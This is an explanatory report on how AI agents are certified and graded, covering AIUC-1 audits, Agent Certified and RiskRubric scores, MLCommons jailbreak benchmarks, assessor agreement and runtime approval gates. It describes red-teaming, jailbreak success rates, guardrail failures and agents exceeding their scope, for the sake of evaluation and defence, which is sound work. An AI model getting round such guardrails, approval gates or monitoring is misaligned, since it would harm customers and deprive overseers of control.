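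Audit reports would be more useful if they stated the criterion for each test, when the company or AIUC set it, and the result. A single pass mark for every agent would work poorly, because a 1% failure rate might be fine for an agent that answers questions about opening hours and disastrous for one that pays suppliers. AIUC told the FSB that acceptance criteria and results belong in the evidence for a high-risk agent, so a buyer who asks a certified vendor for them is only asking for what AIUC recommends.

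### What happens between tests

An agent can change a lot in three months. AIUC-1 requires formal approval for some changes, including a new model, a material change to the system prompt, and added or removed guardrails (E004). The company must also test these changes before release (C002), but it may do so itself. If the shop switches models a week after an outside test, customers could use the new version for almost twelve weeks before AIUC attacks it.

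For other changes, the standard's example threshold is a shift of 10% or more, in either direction, in performance on the company's tests. This could miss serious problems. Suppose the shop's agent resists 99% of attacks, and a small update reduces that to 91%. The score has fallen by only about 8%, but successful attacks have risen from 1 in 100 to 9 in 100. A company should apply such a threshold to the share of attacks that succeed instead of the share resisted, or at least to both.

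Quarterly tests can also miss a temporary failure, such as the fault in Microsoft's Copilot policy. If a guardrail fails for 21 days and is tested once every 91 days, the chance that a test falls within the failure is 21 ÷ 91, or about 23%. With one test a year, it would be about 6%. To notice such failures, a company needs to monitor its own guardrails every day.

Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Buyers should also ask which of the material changes listed by AIUC the vendor has made since then. The requirements call for owners and deadlines for fixing the red team's findings, but they don't explicitly call for a retest of each fix, so a serious failure may have a fix that nobody outside the company has checked.

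### Who chooses the auditor

The vendor selects and pays its auditor. Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, where audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged the report's credibility. An AIUC-1 auditor who questions every document may lose the client next year to a less thorough one. As more firms gain accreditation, vendors will have more choice, which should lower prices but could worsen this problem.

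The division of work limits the damage that an auditor who is too lenient about documents can do. AIUC runs the tests, so the auditor can't make the attacks any easier, and AIUC reviews the auditor's material before it issues a certificate. This protection works only if AIUC itself is strict.

Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most serious of the three problems. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas accredited bodies handle certification for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The AICPA's involvement could bring more outside scrutiny, but AIUC-1 currently rests on AIUC's own authority. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

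AIUC-1 calls for companies to appoint expert third parties for most of its tests and to keep records of these testers' independence. AIUC is independent of the vendor whose agent it tests, but it has an interest in more certificates being issued, and its team also helps vendors find gaps before the audit. A tester who has advised a company on what to fix may find it awkward to report that the fixes don't work.

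Zeltser's closest precedent is the credit rating industry, where borrowers pay for their own ratings. Those payments helped push ratings too high before the 2008 crash.

### Whether insurance makes AIUC strict

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. Neely argues more broadly that an insurer that has to put a price on data leaks and invented facts will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

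The incentive is real, but its strength depends on the numbers. Ignoring premiums, AIUC gains by refusing a certificate to a weak agent only if

chance of a claim × size of the claim × share that AIUC bears > income from the certificate

As an invented example, suppose a certificate would bring AIUC $50,000 and the agent might cause a $2 million claim. If AIUC bears the whole loss, it does better financially by refusing the certificate once the chance of a claim exceeds 2.5%. Insurers commonly pass part of their losses to other insurers, and if AIUC bore only 10%, that threshold would rise to 25%. AIUC would also have its reputation to protect, but a buyer should still ask how much of each loss it keeps.

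The incentive also applies only to harm that the policies cover. AIUC loses no money if an agent leaks personal details and the people affected never claim, or if someone claims against a certified agent whose owner bought no insurance. Neely therefore advises chief executives to ask who the insurer is and what it has excluded.

Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Before 2008, bond insurers such as Ambac badly underestimated the risk of the mortgage securities they guaranteed, even though they would have to pay if borrowers defaulted. Insurers have much less history to learn from with AI agents than they had with mortgages.

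Claims data could show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. AIUC's submission to the FSB contains no claims data, and the first policy for a certified agent dates only from February 2026. Even if 100 insured agents went a year without a claim, the true claim rate could still be about 3% a year. Near-miss data should accumulate faster, and AIUC has asked the FSB to encourage firms to classify near misses in a common way, including which control prevented the loss. Near-miss figures for certified and uncertified agents would be much better evidence than the founders' argument about incentives.

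AIUC also replies that no certificate can replace an institution's own judgement. It warns the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This applies to AIUC too. If its scenarios all miss the same kind of attack, every certified agent could be exposed to it, and AIUC could face many claims in the same month. A deployer can reduce its exposure by hiring a different red team for at least some of its tests.

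### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

A private certificate also doesn't establish that an agent complies with the law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behavior, for example by corrupting their training data or giving them inputs designed to cause mistakes. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't.

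Article 15 is less specific than AIUC-1 about testing. It doesn't require quarterly outside attacks or set a numerical pass mark. But providers must state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. This would give a buyer more information than a certificate that discloses no results.

These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

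The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. AIUC-1 isn't a harmonised standard. Sensiba describes AIUC-1 as putting laws such as the AI Act into operation, and some of the evidence may well help a provider prepare for Article 15. But under the relevant AIUC-1 requirement (E012), a company only has to identify the laws that apply to it and document how it plans to comply, so it could meet the requirement with a good plan that it hasn't carried out.

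## From evidence to a grade: Agent Certified and RiskRubric

An AIUC-1 certificate records that an agent passed but not how well, so a buyer comparing two agents may prefer a grade. Agent Certified mostly grades what the organisation running the agent does, such as how often it tests its guardrails, while RiskRubric mostly grades how the agent behaves under attack.

### Agent Certified's seven dimensions

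The *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) is a proposal from a small publisher, Future Proof Intelligence, despite its official-sounding title. The publisher acknowledges that it isn't an accredited certification body or an official assessor under the EU's AI Act. It published version 2.0 on 24 April 2026, a week after version 1.0. Version 3.0 was due on 1 October but doesn't seem to have appeared. The methodology contains three worked examples but no results from real assessments.

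An assessor scores the agent from 0 to 10 on each of seven dimensions. Trust and Safety, which covers guardrails and red-teaming, has the highest weight, 18 out of 100. The methodology describes what five of the possible scores require:

| Score | Guardrails | Red-teaming | Detection and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 3 | Only the model's defaults | None | Only the model provider's monitoring |
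| 6 | Documented and in use | At least one exercise, with findings tracked | Irregular detection, and a response plan that staff haven't practised |
| 8 | Tested every quarter | Nothing beyond the requirement for a 6 | Continuous detection, a stop switch that non-engineers can use, and a drill in the past six months |
| 10 | Several layers, covering prompt injection, data theft and unsafe tool use | Continuous, with findings in a remediation record | Automatic containment, and a record of at least one real incident that the organisation contained |

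None of these scores depends on how often attacks succeed. An organisation that has never had an incident can't score 10, which seems strange.

For this dimension, the operator has to supply:

- a guardrail specification, with its scope and how often the operator updates it
- a dated red-team report, with evidence of fixes
- a monitoring dashboard or alert settings that show real-time detection of misuse
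- a response plan with named roles and a stop switch that the operator has checked
- an incident log, or confirmation that nothing material has happened and an explanation of what counts as material

Suppose the online shop applies. It has hired a red team once and tracked the findings, but its staff have never practised the response plan, so it gets 6 for Trust and Safety. The table shows the rest of its hypothetical evidence file. Points are the score times the weight, divided by 10.

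| Dimension | Weight | The shop's evidence | Score | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust and Safety | 18 | One red-team exercise, tracked findings, an unpractised response plan | 6 | 10.8 |
| Context Integrity (the information the agent relies on) | 14 | A list of data sources, basic checks on customers' emails | 6 | 8.4 |
| Distribution Control (who can use the agent, and the damage they could do) | 12 | Access by job role, spending caps, the worst loss measured for each tool | 8 | 9.6 |
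| Product Maturity (reliability and control of changes) | 14 | Saved versions of the system prompt, some regression tests | 6 | 8.4 |
| Governance | 16 | A senior owner, regular board reviews, current checks on suppliers | 8 | 12.8 |
| AI Integration (fit with the company's records and approvals) | 12 | Most refunds traceable to the agent, problems sent to a named team | 6 | 7.2 |
| Autonomy Envelope (what the agent may do without approval) | 14 | Written limits, some of them in code, but only engineers can revoke the agent's powers | 6 | 8.4 |

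The total is 65.6, which rounds to 66. Certified starts at 35, Advanced at 55 and Elite at 75, so the shop's agent is graded Advanced. The assessment takes six weeks and relies on documents from the operator. The assessor uses the most cautious reading when they conflict, but no step requires the assessor to test the agent.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose another agent scores 8 on every dimension, for a total of 80. Its operator then drops its own guardrails and has no red-teaming to show, so its Trust and Safety score falls to 3. The total falls by

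(8 − 3) × 18 ÷ 10 = 9 points

That is a loss of 9 points out of 100, or 0.9 on a ten-point scale. An operator could more than offset this loss from missing guardrails by raising its Governance score from 4 to 10, which adds 9.6 points, even if the improvement came from better board minutes.

Future Proof Intelligence tries to prevent this by requiring every dimension to score at least 4 for Certified, 6 for Advanced and 8 for Elite. An agent that misses a minimum drops to the tier below the one its total would earn. The rule is weaker than it looks because it can be read as a drop of only one tier, however far the agent falls below the minimum.

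| Scores | Total | Tier from the total alone | Tier after a drop of one level | Tier if the agent must meet every minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 on everything | 80 | Elite | Elite | Elite |
| 3 in Trust and Safety, 8 elsewhere | 71 | Advanced | Certified | No certificate |
| 3 in Trust and Safety, 9 elsewhere | 79 | Elite | Advanced | No certificate |

In the last row, an operator with no guardrails of its own and no red-teaming could hold an Advanced certificate. Future Proof Intelligence says that tier is sufficient for most standard AI liability insurance.

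The wording allows the stricter reading in the last column, but the worked examples don't settle which reading is correct. In one example, Future Proof Intelligence rates a customer-service chatbot Advanced with a score of 5 for Context Integrity and 63 overall. Advanced requires at least 6 on every dimension, so the chatbot should be Certified under either reading. A buyer should therefore ask for all seven scores and look at the lowest one first.

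### RiskRubric: from attacks to a letter

The Cloud Security Alliance, which also lists AIUC-1 certificates, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to grade AI models. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version that also covers agents and the servers that supply their tools. The alliance planned to launch this version in the third quarter of 2026.

Partner organisations run "scanners", which are automated testing systems, and the alliance controls the method. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the scores on residual risk. In outline, a grade comes about like this:

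1. A scanner gives the agent whole tasks, including hostile ones, and records how often attacks succeed.
2. It combines each attack success rate with the likelihood of the attack and the harm it could do.
3. The results feed into scores for six "pillars".
4. A weighted average of the pillars gives a total from 0 to 100.
5. The total becomes a letter from A to F.

Security has a weight of 20%. Transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and "excessive agency" have 16% each, before adjustments for the type of system. Excessive agency covers whether an agent stays within its scope. It replaces reputation, which Catteddu says mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour.

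Weighting by harm improves on a raw attack success rate, because a rare attack that empties a bank account can count for more than a common one that produces a rude reply. But the final average dilutes failures, as Agent Certified's does. An agent that scores 90 on five pillars and 30 for excessive agency would score about 80 overall with the basic weights. Catteddu doesn't mention a minimum score for a pillar.

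The two schemes could easily give the same agent different grades. The shop could still do well under Agent Certified if it tested its guardrails every quarter, even if every test showed that they stopped only half of attacks. RiskRubric might give the agent an A for resisting every attack, even if nobody at the shop knew how to switch it off. The shop's customers need the agent to resist attacks and the staff to respond when it doesn't, so neither grade can replace the other.

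Commercial interests matter here too. Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026). Tumeryk also helped develop the scoring method and now offers scores under it. However, the rules require scanner operators to keep raw test results for audit and to disclose when they grade their own products.

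### The gap between plain and disguised requests

A single score under attack leaves open whether the attacks caused the failures. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, measures this with the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack

The tests start with harmful requests in plain language, then disguise the same requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points between the two sets of results for 39 text models in the first version of the benchmark.

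Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Unsafe responses rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. This doesn't show that models have become safer, because the two versions of the benchmark used different models, requests, attacks and judges. Both versions were run on models that produce text, so the figures aren't estimates for agents, although a deployer could apply the same formula to an agent's actions.

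The gap between an agent's safety in normal use and under attack can reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime, but to 16.67% of disguised ones. A small gap isn't necessarily good, though. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time normally and 90% under attack has a gap of 9 points, but it is much safer than one that has no gap because it behaves safely 70% of the time in both cases.

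Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests.

They turn unsafe-response rates into grades by comparing each model with a fixed reference model. If the reference gave unsafe responses 10% of the time, a model with a rate between 5% and 15% would be graded "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, which is 0.1%. A buyer therefore needs the reference model's rate to know how often a model graded "Good" gives unsafe responses.

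The AI judge is another weakness. When checked against human labels, it marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe. At those error rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe, but it marked only 18.65% as unsafe under attack. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower in the benchmark than in the check, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to each other.

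### Whether two assessors would agree

Future Proof Intelligence expects two assessors with the same evidence to come within one point of each other on every dimension. It gives no data to support this, and one point can be enough to change a grade. The shop scored exactly 6, the minimum for Advanced, on five dimensions. If a second assessor had an independent 20% chance of giving a 5 on each of them, the shop would have a 67% chance of losing its tier:

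1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Similar schemes rarely measure agreement between assessors. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) had a panel score vendors from 1 to 10 but kept no individual scores, so the panel's level of agreement could not be calculated. It also warns of a halo effect, in which a good impression on one dimension raises the scores on others. An Agent Certified assessor who scores all seven dimensions from one well-written file could easily make this mistake.

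*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how closely two assessors agreed when scoring 30 controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched exactly on 60% of the controls and were within one level on 96.7%. Two people choosing scores at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. The assessors disagreed mostly about controls that had a written description but no settings or other direct evidence to inspect.

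More expertise doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, because they had different principles about what an AI system should do. Auditing controls is a different job from rating a chatbot's answers, but Future Proof Intelligence acknowledges that deciding whether a guardrail is "genuinely effective" also takes expert interpretation.

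Assessors may agree more on a verdict than on the reasons for it. When nine people labelled 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, their labels had a reliability of 0.88 (1 is perfect) on whether a response was unsafe, but 0.63 on whether it helped someone do harm and 0.54 on whether it treated the harm as acceptable.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of assessor. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to place 30 public agents on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. An operator who decides which documents the assessor sees therefore has a lot of influence over the grade, even if the assessor is consistent.

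RiskRubric requires each scanner's scores to stay stable "within reasonable bounds" when it tests the same target again, but Catteddu gives no figure for those bounds. RiskRubric also has a confidence index that reflects how many scanners contributed to a grade. If the index depends only on that number, scores of 30, 60 and 90 from three scanners would produce the same confidence as three scores of 60.

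### Paperwork, weak tests and old grades

Agent Certified can award points for documents without proof that a control works. The shop needs a red-team report to score 6 for Trust and Safety, but the report could show that the $100 refund limit failed in half the tests. The description of a 6 does not require a successful retest.

AgentStripes records the strength of the evidence separately from the rating. A strong guardrail that appears only in documentation gets a high rating with weak evidence. An agent can't get more than two stripes from documents and code, because the higher levels require its safety behaviours to work in actual runs. Naik and colleagues had only code and documentation for the 30 agents. They gave 17 agents one stripe and one agent two, and couldn't grade the other 12 because the AI judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

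This rule seems better than Agent Certified's, but it is also untested against real outcomes. Naik and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and revised some rules after seeing the first results. They say nobody should use a level to decide whether to deploy an agent.

Agent Certified may also reward frequent tests over good ones. Suppose one company reruns the same 50 attacks on its guardrails every quarter, while another hires experts for three weeks once a year. If the companies are otherwise equal, only the first meets the testing requirement for an 8, although the experts would probably find more. Conley and Chang found that attack success rates for the same model differed by as much as 55 percentage points between single prompts and longer conversations. A quarterly test that uses only single prompts could miss most of what a patient attacker would achieve.

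RiskRubric counts successful attacks, so frequent testing does not by itself raise a grade. But a scanner with weak attacks would still give high grades. The requirement for stable scores may even favour fixed attacks over adaptive ones, whose results tend to vary more.

An Agent Certified grade lasts 12 months unless a new tool, data source or model, or a serious incident, calls for reassessment sooner. The operator has up to 90 days to start the reassessment, which takes another six weeks, and the rules don't suspend the grade in the meantime. Buyers could therefore rely on the old grade for more than four months after the shop's agent gained the power to issue store credit.

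Changes to the system prompt aren't on the list and require only a regression test by the operator, even though Voroshilov's simulation showed how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the limits in its prompt. The list covers a provider's model update only if the operator could have refused it. AgentStripes is stricter because a result applies to one release and lapses with the next.

### Gates instead of scores

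In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that evidence should directly change what an agent is allowed to do, and that no average should authorise an action. Zabolotnii proposes a runtime assurance contract, a set of rules that software applies before each consequential action. The contract's mandatory conditions, called gates, can each pass, fail or be unknown. The agent may act only if every gate passes. Otherwise it has to try again, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop.

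For a $180 refund, the shop's gates might be:

- The order data is up to date.
- A member of staff has approved the refund.
- The component making the payment is one that the shop allows for refunds.
- The record of the decision is complete.

If the order data is old, the agent fetches it again. If no one is available to approve the refund, the refund waits, however confident the model is. An approval covers only the version of the refund that the person saw, so the agent needs a new approval if the amount rises to $240.

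The alternative is to add up warning signs and refuse an action once the total reaches a threshold:

refuse if the sum of (weight × warning sign) ≥ threshold

Zabolotnii found this method in a vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. If a message has an 85% probability of asking for someone's login details but the other two signs score near zero, its total is only about 0.38 (0.45 × 0.85), so it gets through.

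To compare the methods, Zabolotnii created 174 file changes that a coding agent might propose and planted a fault in half of them. The table gives the results of the first run.

| Result | Gates | Score with the vendor's settings | Score with the best settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let through, of 63 changes to block | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Let through, of 24 changes that needed review | 7 | 24 | 7 |
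| Refused, of 87 harmless changes | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the best settings, the score made exactly the same decisions as the gates. Zabolotnii proves that this happens when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided that each warning is either on or off and both methods use the same detectors. Any single warning is then enough for a refusal, as it is with the gates.

Agent Certified's average is far from meeting that condition. An agent with 0 for Trust and Safety and 10 for everything else would total 82, well above the 75 needed for Elite. Only the minimum score requirements would prevent it from being rated Elite.

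In a second test, an AI model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors. Of these, 79 had faults, and both methods let 35 of the 79 through. Some of those were outside what the detectors were built to catch or were flaws in the test, but 16 of the remaining 62 faults still got through. No decision rule can act on a problem that its detectors all miss, so a company with poor guardrail coverage will gain little by replacing its score with gates.

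Zabolotnii also tested whether the contract needs to track changes over time. On 18 invented sequences of events, the full contract made the right decision every time, while gates that ignored earlier steps were right on 12. In another 24 invented cases, an ordinary system with the same features matched the contract on all 72 decisions. The features seem useful, but these tests give no reason to prefer this particular design. Zabolotnii wrote the gates and most of the tests, and nobody has yet shown that the contract reduces harm in a deployed system.

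### The case for a score

Gates work well for deciding whether a single refund should go ahead, but they don't help a buyer choose between ten suppliers. Few buyers can read a red-team report on each agent and judge which is safest. Insurers have to set a premium based on what they learn about an agent, and Future Proof Intelligence argues that they currently lack a consistent signal. A published score also gives operators a reason to improve and a way to show that they have.

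These benefits depend on the score predicting incidents, and neither Future Proof Intelligence nor Catteddu offers evidence that agents with higher grades cause fewer of them. The closest result is for a different measure, CLEAR, which combines cost, speed and reliability with other test results. Naik and colleagues report that it correlated at 0.83 with the readiness ratings of 15 people who manage AI deployments, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This shows that CLEAR agrees with expert opinion, but the experts could be wrong about which agents will fail.

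Agent Certified's methodology forbids payment for better scores, but Future Proof Intelligence still has a financial reason to present its grades as useful to insurers, because it also runs websites for companies seeking insurance for their agents. Agent Certified's *Partners and Inclusion Criteria* (2026) anticipates a paid tier for institutional partners in 2027.

Minimum scores and caps are a reasonable compromise. The buyer still gets one number, but good paperwork can't make up for missing guardrails. The cap has to reflect how serious the failure is, so an agent that has never faced a red team should get no certificate instead of dropping one tier. However, a small disagreement between assessors can change the grade when a score is near the minimum, so a second assessor should check any score within a point of it.

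How the operator reports the grade also matters. Naik and colleagues insist that "a bare stripe count is not a result" and require it to appear with the version, the date, the strength of the evidence and the assessor's relationship to the developer. For the shop, that would mean replacing "66, Advanced" with something like "66, Advanced, lowest score 6 for Trust and Safety, based on documents and one red-team exercise, assessed independently in May, before the agent could issue store credit".
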